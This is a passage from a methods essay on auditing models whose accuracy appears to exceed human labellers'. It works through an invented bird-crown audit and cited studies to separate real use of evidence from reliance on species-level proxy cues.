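Two members of the first group agree on 74.5% of the photographs, so the ceiling for single labels is at most 85.0%. The majority vote of that group's three labels matches the label from a member of the second group 80.7% of the time. A model with access to the whole population's answers could do at least as well, so the ceiling is between 80.7% and 85.0%. The bird model matches labels from the second group 78.7% of the time.

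A score clearly above 85% would have suggested leaked labels or a faulty ceiling. The model's score is below the whole range, so averaging out human error could explain its lead, but so could any proxy cue that predicts crowns well enough.

The auditors also need to know how much chance could have changed these figures. If they resample only the photographs, the margin of error on the 78.7% is about 1.3 points. But annotators differ, and one careless person affects hundreds of labels. If the annotators' accuracy varies with a standard deviation of five points, resampling the annotators as well raises the margin to 1.9 points. If the same three people had made up the second group throughout, the margin would have been nearly five points.

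Resampling doesn't correct a biased estimate. Inoshita simulated 100 datasets with three annotators per text and a known lowest possible error rate of 26.1%. The simplest method treats the observed split among the annotators as the true split. Its intervals were less than three points wide, and none contained the true value. A more elaborate method's intervals contained it in 75 datasets, or 89 with five annotators per text. The range between the simplest method and one that tends to overestimate the error contained the true value every time, which is a good reason to report a range for the ceiling.

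### Step three: subtract what the class predicts

Next, the auditors score two predictors that don't use the photographs. The base-rate predictor always answers "absent" and matches 64% of the second group's labels. The class-only predictor is given the correct species, answers with that species' most common training label, and matches 78.0%. The model matches 78.7%, so species membership can explain nearly all of its score, while base rates alone can't.

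A simple measure, which is original to this account, puts the difference on a scale:

gain = (model − class-only) / (ceiling − class-only)

All three scores must use the same instance-level labels. A gain of 0 means the model does no better than someone who knows only the species, and a gain of 1 means it reaches the ceiling. With a ceiling of 85.0%, the bird model's gain is 0.7 / 7.0, or 0.10, with a margin of error of about 0.11. With the lower ceiling of 80.7%, the gain is about a quarter.

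The gain is undefined for class-level labels. As Saralajew and colleagues point out, a table of species labels scores 100% on them. The ceiling is also 100%, so the formula divides by zero. On the workers' labels for the same birds, the models score slightly below the table, which makes the numerator negative. But nobody can calculate the denominator with only one label per photograph.

A large gain would rule out the class as the whole explanation, though the extra information could still come from the background or the annotators' habits. A small gain is harder to interpret, for two reasons:

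- **The class-only predictor has an advantage.** It knows the correct species, while a real model sometimes gets the species wrong. Researchers can also give it the species that the model predicted, to see how much of the score the model's own recognition of species could explain.
- **The gain measures accuracy and not the use of evidence.** A further annotator, who looks at every crown, matches only 74.5% of the labels and so has a gain of −0.5. A model that examined every crown and was right 91% of the time would have the same gain as the bird model, even if it knew nothing about species.

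### Step four: recruit new annotators

Inoshita notes that splitting the test annotators doesn't remove every overlap, because a classifier may have learned from the same people's labels during training. The bird model had, so the auditors recruit 20 people who labelled none of the training photographs and give them the original instructions. The model matches their labels 78.4% of the time, compared with 78.7% before, so copying individual annotators explains little or none of its lead.

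A large fall in the model's score would have been ambiguous, because the new annotators might have been less careful. The auditors would have needed to check whether these annotators also agreed with one another less than the original ones had, and whether the class-only predictor's score had fallen as much as the model's.

Evidence from language datasets suggests that testing a model on annotators absent from its training data will often reveal little loss in performance. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) ran this test on models that receive information about individual annotators and found little or no loss on most of the datasets with many annotators. The sentiment dataset was an exception, at least for one of the two ways of representing an annotator. Even if a model passes the test, habits that all annotators share could still explain its advantage. Geva and colleagues suggest running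 such tests during data collection, when it is easier to correct an overreliance on a few people.

### Step five: look at separate concepts and contested items

An average over many concepts can hide the ones on which a model does badly. One test is to check whether accuracy falls on concepts that people find hard to agree on, but the result is difficult to interpret.

In *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports*, Mouheb, Pomp and colleagues (2026) used the language model LLaMA 3.1 to extract 30 variables from 947 Dutch brain scan reports. Medical students labelled the reports, and two students independently labelled 100 of them. For 17 clinical variables with a fixed set of answers, the researchers compared the students' agreement (kappa) with the model's balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common answers equal weight.

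| Agreement between students | Variables | Model's average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| High (kappa of at least 0.80) | 10 | 82.0% |
| Moderate (0.60 to 0.80) | 5 | 77.4% |
| Low (below 0.60) | 2 | 86.0% |

Accuracy did not fall on the variables with weak agreement, but the data are too limited to show that noisy labels do no harm or that the model relies on something the students didn't use. The last row averages only two variables, at 97% and 75%. Across all 17 variables, the correlation between kappa and accuracy was 0.26, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.77, so there could be a strong relationship or none.

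The variable with the lowest kappa, 0.39, was superficial siderosis, a sign of past bleeding on the surface of the brain. Only one of the 100 reports mentioned it. The published scores are consistent with one student marking that report and three others, and the second student marking only that report. They would then have agreed on 97 of the 100 reports. Mouheb and colleagues also attribute the low kappa to the rarity of the finding. The low kappa is therefore little evidence that people found the question difficult.

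At the other extreme, the students agreed almost perfectly on the score for shrinkage at the back of the brain (a kappa of 0.94), but the model's balanced accuracy was only 58%. Across the variables, its most common mistake was confusing findings ruled out in the report with findings not mentioned there. When a model does poorly on variables that people find easy, its errors can hide any effect of label noise on the other variables.

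Even with more data, accuracy that stays level could mean either that the model averages out independent errors or that it uses a proxy cue that remains clear when the real evidence is ambiguous. Falling accuracy wouldn't rule out a proxy, because noisier labels lower any model's score. Researchers should therefore compare the model with both the ceiling and the class-only predictor for each concept.

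Contested items need similar care, because models with almost the same overall accuracy can perform very differently on them. Muhumuza and colleagues trained three versions of BERT on HateXplain, all with almost the same overall accuracy. On disputed posts that the majority of annotators called offensive, the standard version was right 45% of the time, while a version with a separate output for each annotator was right only 25%.

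A model can score lower on disputed items even when they are no harder for it. Every photograph in the invented dataset is equally hard, but the bird model matches the first group's majority label on 91% of the photographs when all three people agreed and only 79% when they split. The labels are less reliable when people split, so the score falls even though the model is just as accurate. Against the second group's labels, it scores 78.7% on both sets of photographs. One group should therefore decide which items are contested, and another should supply the labels for scoring.

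The most informative photographs show birds that differ from the rest of their species. In 129 photographs, all three annotators in the first group contradict the species' usual answer. Annotators in the second group also give the unusual answer on 82% of these photographs, but the model does so on only 27%. This gap rules out a crown detector that is equally accurate on every bird. The model may still use crowns, because the unusual birds might also be smaller in the picture or less well lit.

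### Step six: change the evidence and keep the class

The auditors take 300 photographs of birds with the usual crown for their species and digitally recolour only the crown, turning red crowns black and other crowns red. As a control, they recolour a tail patch of the same size in separate copies of the photographs.

Annotators label the new crown correctly 85% of the time, compared with 28% for the model. Recolouring the tail changes the model's answer in only 2% of cases, so the crown has some effect, but the rest of the bird usually has a larger one. As with the blue jays that Bader and colleagues altered, the model may have mislabelled some edited birds because the edits looked artificial. The result on the real unusual birds makes this less likely to explain most of the failures.

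The developers' claim was partly right. On their photographs, the model is correct about 91% of crowns and people about 85%. But the model mostly relies on what is typical of the species. If half the birds in a new collection had unusual crowns, its accuracy would fall to about 63%, while people's would stay at 85%.

A model that passed this last step would be using the crown, but it could still repeat mistakes that annotators share.

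### What the tests cost

Labelling each image several times takes the most work. The invented audit needs 12,000 labels for one concept before anyone recruits new annotators or edits a photograph. Labelling CUB's 5,794 test photographs six times for all 28 groups of concepts would take almost a million judgements.

Calderon and colleagues' method needs only three annotators and 50 to 100 items. That may be enough to justify replacing people with a model when the margin favours the model, but it is too few to detect a modest lead reliably. With 100 photographs per annotator, the bird model's lead of 5.7 points would be little more than one standard error.

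Studies give conflicting advice on whether to use a fixed annotation budget for more items or more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were more stable when each item had one rating than when half as many items had two. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that comparisons between two models could be more reproducible with fewer items and as many as 100 ratings for each. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for how each person rates across items raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

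These studies compare systems, but estimating a noise ceiling requires repeated labels. Calculating the gain requires them only for the ceiling. One label per photograph is enough to compare the model with the class-only predictor, since the noise affects both. The auditors could label all 2,000 photographs once and 300 of them another five times, which would take 3,500 labels instead of 12,000. But those 300 would include only about 19 unusual birds on which three annotators agreed, too few for a precise estimate. To keep the design with fewer labels, the auditors would have to deliberately search for young birds and birds with odd plumage.
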